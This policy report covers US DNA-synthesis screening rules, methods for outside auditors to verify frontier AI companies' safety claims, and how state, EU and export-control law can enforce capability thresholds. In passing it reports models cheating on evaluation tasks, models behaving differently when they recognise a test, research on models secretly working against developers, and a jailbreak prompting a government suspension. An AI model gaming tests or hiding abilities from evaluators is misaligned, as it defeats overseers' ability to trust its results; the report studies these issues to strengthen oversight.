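Screening of DNA orders began as a voluntary practice in the United States. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organizations developed screening software in the following years. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a 2024 federal framework required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. The framework relied on suppliers' own statements that they screened. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

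The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties:

- Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers.
- The suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, with software that the federal standards institute, NIST, has verified. They also have to confirm who their customers are, report any order that the software flags, and hold on to their records for eight years or longer.
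- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

NIST will test software and suppliers with simulated attacks, so compliance no longer depends on a supplier's word. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was responsible. This makes the policy verifiable and enforceable, unlike the AI companies' own frameworks. However, it does not take full effect until October 2027, and it applies only to people and organizations that accept federal research money.

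*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, gives American experts' reactions to the new US policy on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thinks its 50-letter minimum leaves a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it doesn't apply to the many benchtop machines already in use, whose makers are only encouraged to buy them back. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work. A later president could also revoke the policy.

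No federal law requires suppliers to screen orders from privately funded customers. A Senate bill, S. 3741, and a House bill, H.R. 10197, would go further, but in mid-November NTI was still urging Congress to combine them and pass the result in 2027. Both bills will lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January. California's AB 1864 would impose state rules on manufacturers and suppliers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) describes a version that required makers of gene synthesis machines to follow the September 2024 revision of the federal framework, which the federal government has since replaced. GovBuddy's *AB 1864* still described the measure as a bill on 3 October, so it may not have become law.

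The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024, and no general legal duty to screen appears to have replaced it. Separate laws restrict dangerous pathogens and the export of some of their genetic material, so British suppliers already need to recognize certain sequences to comply with these laws.

The European Union likewise requires licences to export genetic material from listed pathogens. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers of sensitive biotechnology products, including synthetic DNA, to check orders and customers. The European Parliament and member governments have to approve it, and its screening duties do not appear to be in force.

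American rules may nevertheless influence suppliers elsewhere. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that conditions on access to the US market could give foreign suppliers a commercial reason to screen orders, without a new treaty. A supplier will have a strong reason to qualify if it wants to sell to American universities, but not if it sells only to private customers or outside the United States.

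## How outsiders can check a company's results

An inspector can check a DNA supplier by placing a test order and seeing whether the supplier refuses it. An AI company is harder to check because it holds the model, the test records and the customer accounts, and can usually decide which of these outsiders see. The evidence an outsider needs depends on what the company claims.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

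A company that releases a powerful model may claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that its safeguards work, or that the company followed its own safety policy. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a company can follow its policy and still release a dangerous model if the policy sets a weak threshold.

To confirm that a model lacks an ability, an auditor needs a version without safeguards, as much computing time as a serious attacker would use, and complete records of every attempt. The auditor also needs permission to train a copy briefly on the dangerous task. Copies saved earlier in training help too. If a model could complete a network attack in March but fails in April, the developer may have removed the ability or only taught the model to fail the test. OpenAI stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that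 it had given outside testers early copies of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch.

To confirm that safeguards work, an auditor has to try to get round them in the version of the model that customers use. If the company restricts the model to vetted customers, the auditor also needs to know how often it approves a false identity and how often criminals take over an honest customer's account. For example, a company with 20,000 vetted accounts might approve four of 200 test applications made under false identities, or 2 per cent. At that rate, if 1,000 criminals applied in a year, about 20 would get in. If criminals also took over one in 200 existing accounts, they would gain another 100. An auditor who tested only the identity checks would miss those 100 accounts, out of about 120 that criminals controlled.

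Testers can measure false approvals with little help from the company, but most evidence of stolen accounts is in the company's login records. Even the company can count only the thefts it detects, so its figure is a minimum.

To check whether a company followed its policy, an auditor mainly needs to find out who did what and when. The auditor can compare the date of the final test report with the date executives approved the release. Internal messages and interviews may reveal a worrying result that never reached the report. Outsiders now lack a list of worrying results that includes those the company did not act on, and an auditor with this access could compile one.

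Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organizing audits around developers' safety claims. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, wants each developer to state its claims so that evaluators can try to verify or disprove them and publish what they find. Specific claims are better than a general assurance that a model is safe because evaluators can disprove them. But a company could choose only the claims it expects to pass, so evaluators should be able to add their own.

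### Why a low score is weak evidence

As on the cyber range, a failure is weaker evidence than a success, because the testers may not have drawn the ability out. Two reports might give the same score of zero but provide different amounts of evidence, depending on how good each test is at finding the ability. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is an even chance that a model has the ability. A failure lowers that chance to about 9 per cent if the test would detect the ability 90 per cent of the time, but only to about 38 per cent if the test would detect it 40 per cent of the time.

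Testers can miss a model's ability if they use poor instructions, poor software or too small a token budget. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found that a model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Auditors can look for such differences by comparing test results with records of the model's behavior in ordinary use.

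Test results can depend heavily on how testers score the attempts. In METR's June 2026 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol could complete tasks of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and of more than 270 hours if it counted as success. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, the difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

A threshold of 40 hours would lie between the two estimates, so whether the model had crossed it would depend on the scoring rule. The lower estimate counts every task on which the model cheated as a failure, although it might have managed some of them honestly. The higher one gives it credit for work it didn't do. Testers could resolve some of this uncertainty by removing the shortcuts and running the tasks again. Auditors need the complete records because they can't tell from the final figure alone that the result depends on how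 cheating was scored.

Testing AI systems as people use them adds uncertainty. Anka Reuel of Stanford University told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary more as testers move from a single model to a complete system and then to several agents working together. Careful testers would therefore report what they tried and for how long, and write "we did not find this ability" instead of "the model lacks it".

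### Who does the checking now

Outsiders check companies' results in four main ways.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker sees | What the checker may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute tests a model before release | Government, but in the US the company decides whether to take part | Taxpayers | The model, sometimes without safeguards | Varies; the UK institute publishes many results, while US officials need not publish any |
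| Evaluators work inside the company | The company | Donors in METR's case; Anthropic in Accenture's | Internal models, records and some staff | Their own findings, usually after the company removes confidential material |
| Company hires an auditor for a defined task | The company | The company | What the contract covers | What the contract allows |
| Outside organization runs a held-out test | The organization that keeps the test | That organization or its sponsors | The model's answers | Scores, but not the questions |

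Government institutes have no product to sell and can draw on classified knowledge of real attackers. Their main disadvantage is that they often see a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it. The danger then depends partly on whether the company monitors that use and how it responds to warning signs, and a test of the finished model provides little evidence about either.

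Contracted testers can start earlier. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported outside evaluations of early models since GPT-4 and lets outside laboratories apply their own methods. For GPT-5, the evaluations covered offensive cyber ability, deception and planning laboratory experiments, among other subjects.

A contract can create a conflict of interest, however, especially if the auditor has other business with the company. Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.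 Accenture doesn't meet that standard, although its staff may do careful work.

Elon Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models, Rubio-Licht reports. Rivals would have the skill and motive to find faults. But they might also learn a competitor's secrets, and they would gain from delaying its launch, so a neutral party would have to confirm their findings.

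Held-out tests give the company the least influence over the result, but they are hard to keep secret. If testers send their questions to a model on the company's servers, the company can record the questions and train its next model on them. A tester with 600 questions who uses 60 for each new model would run out after ten models. Using fewer per model would make the scores less precise, and even with 60, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Testers could safely reuse questions if they ran the model on their own computers, but developers are reluctant to hand over their weights.

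### The evaluators promised in September

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed his company to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. By early December, Anthropic had clearly begun doing so. OpenAI had signed agreements for narrower work, but it was not clear whether all of its evaluators had started.

Anthropic announced the start of METR's outside evaluation in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and about as much access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices,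 but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted information.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. This review is more relevant to biological thresholds than most of the other embedded work, so it is unfortunate that SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish it. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after the review.

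OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their terms. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for working against their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
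- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz reasonably compares this to contract work. None of the four firms is responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed OpenAI's cyber or biological thresholds.

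Apollo had not said when its pilot would begin, according to UA.News. Apollo can examine only the agreed claims, models and time periods. It can have substantive discussions only with employees OpenAI has approved, though it may propose others. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the program falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until the company fired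 him. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organizations.

The restriction on interviews matters most for checking whether a company followed its policy. For example, if an employee tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This protection is useful only if the employee gets to speak to Apollo.

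### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's data since August under a separate arrangement to find out whether the company's models were improving faster and how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research. METR spent about 11 weeks on the review, and the results, published on 5 November, show the value and limits of deep access.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with a recent model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher partly because it included unreleased models. Outsiders who tested only public models would have missed some of the acceleration.

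KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies have given it free use of their models. Anthropic had invited METR, but METR's willingness to contradict the company is fairly good evidence of its independence.

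Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

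He may be right, but the same argument would justify hiding almost any evidence of rapid progress. A second reviewer with access to the full report and no stake in Anthropic could decide whether each redaction was necessary. METR can challenge the redactions publicly in its new embedded role, but nobody can overrule Anthropic.

The review also affected the debate over one of Anthropic's own thresholds. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of whether it had. Without METR's report, outsiders would have had much less basis for questioning that analysis.

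### Secrets and tiered disclosure

People who test for dangerous capabilities have better reasons for secrecy than protecting a company's lead. Test questions about how to make a virus more transmissible could help someone who wants to do it, especially if the answers are included. A working attack on a piece of software is dangerous until the software's owners have fixed the flaw. Even a harmless question is much less useful as a test once developers can train their models on it.

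If officials announce only that a model is below a classified threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is strict, whether the test was good, or whether officials changed either one after seeing the result.

Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure. The public would see unclassified ratings, companies would receive confidential findings about their models, and only people with security clearance would see the details of dangerous capabilities. For example, after a cyber test, the public might learn that a model had crossed the threshold. The company would learn which safeguards had failed, and the working attack would stay classified. Nguyen and colleagues want to define the levels before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set limits.

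This arrangement is sensible, but the public learns very little from a rating alone. The public level should also include the threshold, the exact version of the model, the computing budget, the number of attempts and a description of any evidence withheld. None of this would help someone build a weapon. "Could not be determined" should be a possible rating, because otherwise testers will have to present inconclusive results as reassuring.

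The confidential level is the easiest to abuse, because a company would want to hide embarrassing findings there. A rule could limit confidentiality to specific trade secrets and security weaknesses, and an independent reviewer could settle disputes. For example, if monitoring misses 30 per cent of simulated attacks, the company has a good reason to hide which attacks get through, at least until it fixes the problem, but a much weaker reason to hide the percentage.

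Testers can also prove that they didn't change a secret test after seeing the results. Before running the test, they publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the test file that would change if anyone altered the file. Once the questions are no longer useful or dangerous, they publish the file, and anyone can recalculate the code to check that it matches. Testers couldn't safely publish biological questions that remain dangerous, so a second team with clearance would have to check those.

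### What the Carnegie report proposes

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues) on 10 November 2026 as a guide to putting California's SB 53 into practice. Under its approach, which comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies check whether the companies' statements are true and their methods effective.

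Singer and colleagues defend this division of work by arguing that a government may entrench bad rules if it acts before it understands a new technology, but people may suffer serious harm if it waits. Disclosure and verification produce evidence for better rules later. The report therefore examines practical choices, such as which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. It recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

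Detailed frameworks would make verification much easier, because an official can check a promise to run 59 attempts on a named cyber range but can hardly check a promise to test "rigorously". However, a company that knows officials will check every detail has a reason to promise less. Companies also design their own practices, so officials could confirm that a company kept to its threshold even if the threshold was weak. They would need a common minimum standard to judge whether it was strict enough.

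The approach also requires more skilled people than the government has so far. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that her organization has the money to hire more researchers but struggles to find them, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The Carnegie report's list of contributors shows how small this field is. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI, and another writer works for Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors. Carnegie discloses these positions, and they don't discredit the report. But the people best qualified to check an AI company have often worked in the industry or will later.

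Nguyen and colleagues propose making evaluation a profession, with stable careers, scholarships in return for public service, and rules on conflicts of interest. Such rules could require evaluators to wait a year before joining a company they had assessed. The wait would protect their independence, but it might discourage some of the few qualified people from becoming evaluators unless the pay made up for it.

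## How a threshold can be enforced

An evaluator who finds that a company broke its safety policy can publish the finding, but only an authority with legal powers can fine the company or stop a release. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and the European Union has its AI Act. In June 2026, the US government instead used export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

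To see how these powers differ, suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue promises in its published framework that any model able to complete a 32-step network attack unaided will go only to vetted customers. In February 2027, its new model completes the attack in four of ten attempts. A rival has just launched a similar model, so on 1 March the company releases its own to everyone. Public release earns it an extra $300 million a year, as in the earlier made-up example.

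### The release under three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and they break the law if they don't follow it.

By the time it releases a model, the company must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and their results. An accurate report would show that the model had crossed the threshold. If the company falsely wrote that the promised safeguards were in place, that would be a second violation. But the company doesn't have to notify any official that a model has crossed a threshold. It regularly sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risk, which cover only its internal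 use of models.

The company must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The release alone is not such an incident. A cyberattack counts as a catastrophe under the law only if it causes more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and the model acted without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directed the model throughout a $2 billion attack, the company could argue that it had nothing to report.

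The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect the company or test the model. Only the attorney general can sue. The attorney general would probably learn of the broken promise from the company's own report or from an employee. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they come forward. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments removed contractors from this protection, narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

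The extra revenue from public release is about $820,000 a day, so the maximum fine would equal about 29 hours of that revenue. SB 53 does not specify whether each day of public access counts as a new violation, and it gives the attorney general no explicit power to stop the release.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it would also cover the case. LegiPlex, a legislative database, records that the final amendments to the law were enacted in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definition of an incident but requires a report within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

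New York also bars large developers from operating in the state unless they file a disclosure statement with the new office. The statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The office can't refuse a statement because a model is dangerous, so the requirement doesn't work as a safety licence. An earlier version of the law would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $30 million. Negotiations with the governor removed the ban and most of the fine.

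Illinois was the first of the three states to require an outside audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to register from January 2027, but the duties to follow a framework and hire an auditor each year begin in January 2028. The release in March 2027 would therefore not violate the framework duty. In March 2028 it would be a violation, with the same maximum fines as in New York, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

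The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company or receive payment that depends on the result. It can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, and must describe any material departure from the law's requirements. The auditor would very likely discover the broken promise, though perhaps months after the release. The company then has 30 days to publish the audit report, and it can redact trade secrets and security details even from the copy it sends to the attorney general.

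### The release under European law

The EU AI Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the one in the state laws. A company whose model reaches the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

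The act's code of practice is a detailed guide to compliance that companies may choose to sign. If the company had signed, it would normally have to give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. Officials would then see the cyber result without relying on an employee to come forward.

The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself or appoint experts to test it. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company, that would be about $1.5 billion. If the company stood to gain $300 million by not complying, it would have reason to comply if it saw more than a one-in-five chance of paying the full amount. A single $1 million fine wouldn't outweigh that gain even if the company were certain to pay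 it.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
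| Who checks compliance | Attorney general | New office and attorney general | Attorney general, with yearly outside audits | AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; Commission enforcement August 2026 |

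### Why a weaker framework carries less risk

Suppose a second company releases an equally dangerous model to the public on the same day. In its framework, this company promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards" for models with strong cyber abilities, and it did consider them. California can fine the first company for breaking its framework, but the second company kept its promise. The company that made the clearer commitment therefore faces the greater legal risk.

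This gap exists in all three states. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and structure of the other two. All three require a developer to describe the thresholds it uses, but none sets a minimum. New York asks for a description "in detail", which would make the second company's framework harder to defend, but a developer can still describe a weak threshold in detail.

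A company can also weaken its framework shortly before a release. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, so it could change its rule on 28 February, release the model on 1 March and publish the new rule in late March. A court might well hold the company to the old version until it published the new one, but the statute does not settle this.

A company can also keep its stricter promises in a different document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company may reasonably want to promise more than the law requires without risking a fine for every lapse, but readers then can't assume that its best-known safety policy is the one California can enforce. The attorney general could argue that SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough to include both documents.

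SB 53 limits how weak a framework can be. It requires a "compliant document" that covers ten subjects, including thresholds and safeguards, and the attorney general could argue that a framework with no usable cyber threshold doesn't comply. The frameworks are public, so customers and legislators can see which companies promise little. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 will not and should not be the last US regulation of advanced AI.

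A real dispute in February 2026 resembled the imagined case. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyber capability, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute therefore depended on what OpenAI had meant by its own wording, and a shared rule written by someone else would have left less room for that defence.

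As of early December 2026, the attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 against OpenAI or any other developer. The European Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under its rules for general-purpose models either, though it had held that power for only four months.

### Whether the European code closes the gap

Every company that signs the safety chapter of the European code must assess four risks, including cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. For each risk, it must define measurable levels based on what a model can do. It may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and in most cases it must also have outside evaluators test the model.

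The second company's promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" would not meet these requirements. The act itself also imposes a duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, so the Commission can find safeguards inadequate even if they match the company's own framework. A weak promise therefore protects the company much less in Europe than in California.

But each company still chooses where to set its levels and what counts as acceptable. One could set its cyber level at one success in ten attempts on the simulated network, and another at five in ten. Both levels are measurable, but a model that succeeds four times in ten crosses only the first. The AI Office can object to the second level, but has no published number to compare it with. It would have to argue each case on the evidence, against a company that knows the model better than the Office does.

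Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, or sign only part of it, as xAI did with the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission that it complies with the act by other adequate means, but it avoids the code's more specific promises. If the AI Office published a common floor of the kind Anterola and colleagues propose, it could apply the same measure to all companies, whether or not they sign.

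### The suspension of Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the order arrived.

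News reports differ on how long the suspension lasted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gives two weeks, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes a "roughly three-week freeze". According to Anthropic's own notice, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers regained access on 1 July.

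A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the order came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The department regulates exports of sensitive technology under a 2018 law. It can treat giving such technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which would explain why the order covered Anthropic's staff. The letter does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell which provision it relied on. The 2018 law exempts most such decisions from the usual public notice and court review requirements, so officials did not have to persuade a judge first. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

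The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It said the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor flaws that were already known, and said that other public models could find them too. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have had evidence it couldn't share.

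The Next Web reports that the suspension ended through negotiation, with the Commerce Department dropping its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

The case shows that the US government can stop a hosted model within hours. In a real emergency that speed would be very valuable, because criminals can start using a jailbreak the day they learn of it. A procedure that required months of testing could leave the model open to them throughout.

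But without a published threshold, nobody outside the government could tell whether the order was justified. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models already on the market and concluded that the jailbreak added little. Officials may have compared Fable 5 with a world without such models, or worried about what else the jailbreak could unlock. Both sides could have been right by their own standards. Other developers also couldn't learn from the order how strong their safeguards had to be. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases.

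The government could have acted just as quickly under a published threshold. Congress could allow an emergency order to take effect immediately but expire after 14 days unless officials named the threshold the model had crossed and gave a judge the evidence, in secret if necessary. Under that rule, the Fable 5 order would have expired on 26 June, four days before the government lifted it.

### Bills in Congress

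No federal law yet provides such a procedure. Anthropic's draft bill would require a court hearing before the government could block a model, and the Senate draft described earlier would let the federal government block unsafe models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an older bipartisan bill in September 2025 that would bar developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, more than the $820,000 a day the imagined company gains from public release, so the company would lose money every day it broke the rule. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

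A federal law might override the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and the following month the department set up a task force to do so.

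### Comparing the levers

Governments have other ways to put pressure on a company. The table compares six levers for a model that a company runs on its own servers. The times are rough estimates.

| Lever | Time to take effect | What the authority or plaintiff must show | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control order | Hours | Little, at least at first | US companies and US technology |
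| Fine | Months or years | A breach of a framework or legal duty | Developers with business or assets in the jurisdiction |
| Exclusion from a market | Weeks or months | A failed test or a serious risk, depending on the law | Anyone who wants to sell there |
| Liability in court | Years, after harm | Usually carelessness that caused the harm | Anyone whose assets a court can reach |
| Government purchasing | Days for a new contract, longer for existing ones | Failure to meet the buyer's terms | Companies that want government business |
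| Conditions on computing services | Days, once rules exist | That a customer lacks a required test | Anyone who rents computers from covered providers |

Barring a model from the market is the best way to enforce a capability threshold. If the law requires a passing test before release, the authority doesn't have to prove that anyone would suffer harm, and the developer loses revenue until it complies. The European Commission has the power to withdraw a model, but this is slower because the Commission normally has to evaluate the model first.

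Liability could cost a company far more than a fine, but it is hard to prove. A hospital hit by ransomware would have to show that the gang used the company's model and that the missing safeguards would probably have stopped the attack. The framework the company broke would help the hospital's case, since it records which safeguards the company considered necessary. The second company's vague framework would again give a plaintiff less evidence.

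Some legislators want to protect developers from liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would instead have protected developers whose models a state-approved private auditor had certified. The California approach is better in principle because a developer would have to satisfy an outsider. Under the Illinois bill, a weak protocol might earn as much protection as a strong one. But SB 813 would have given companies a strong reason to look for the most lenient auditor.

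Government purchasing is flexible, but officials can use it for purposes unrelated to safety thresholds. In February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to supply a model without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A company that fears losing contracts might conclude that stricter safeguards are a commercial risk. A law could reduce this problem by tying purchasing decisions to a published test.

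A law could enforce the threshold through cloud companies by having them refuse to run a model above the compute threshold until its developer produced a test result. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule requiring US cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report their large training runs. Regulating a few large providers would reach many developers, but it wouldn't reach a company like Google that owns its data centres unless the law also covered internal use.

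### Downloadable models and foreign developers

If the imagined company published its model's weights on 1 March instead of offering the model through its own servers, this would count as a release under SB 53, because the law's definition includes making a model available for copying and modification. California could fine the company, but the fine would not remove the copies people had downloaded. An export-control order would also come too late, and US export rules generally don't cover technology that is already freely available. The Commission could order a recall, and popular download sites would probably comply, but people who already had the weights could keep sharing them.

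After publication, the company could still be held liable, though a court would have to decide how much blame belongs to whoever removed the safeguards. Conditions on computing services could also keep the model off the large clouds, which would make very large attacks more expensive, but a gang with its own hardware could still run it. The law must therefore penalize publishing weights without a threshold test heavily enough to deter the company.

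Foreign developers may not meet the legal definitions at all. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used about 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Evo 2, training took about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

operations. This is about 3 per cent of the threshold in the three state laws and a third of the European one. Newer open models may use much more computation, but a developer below the threshold has no duties under the state laws, and one above it with revenue under $500 million avoids most of them. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, which makes the European law harder to avoid.

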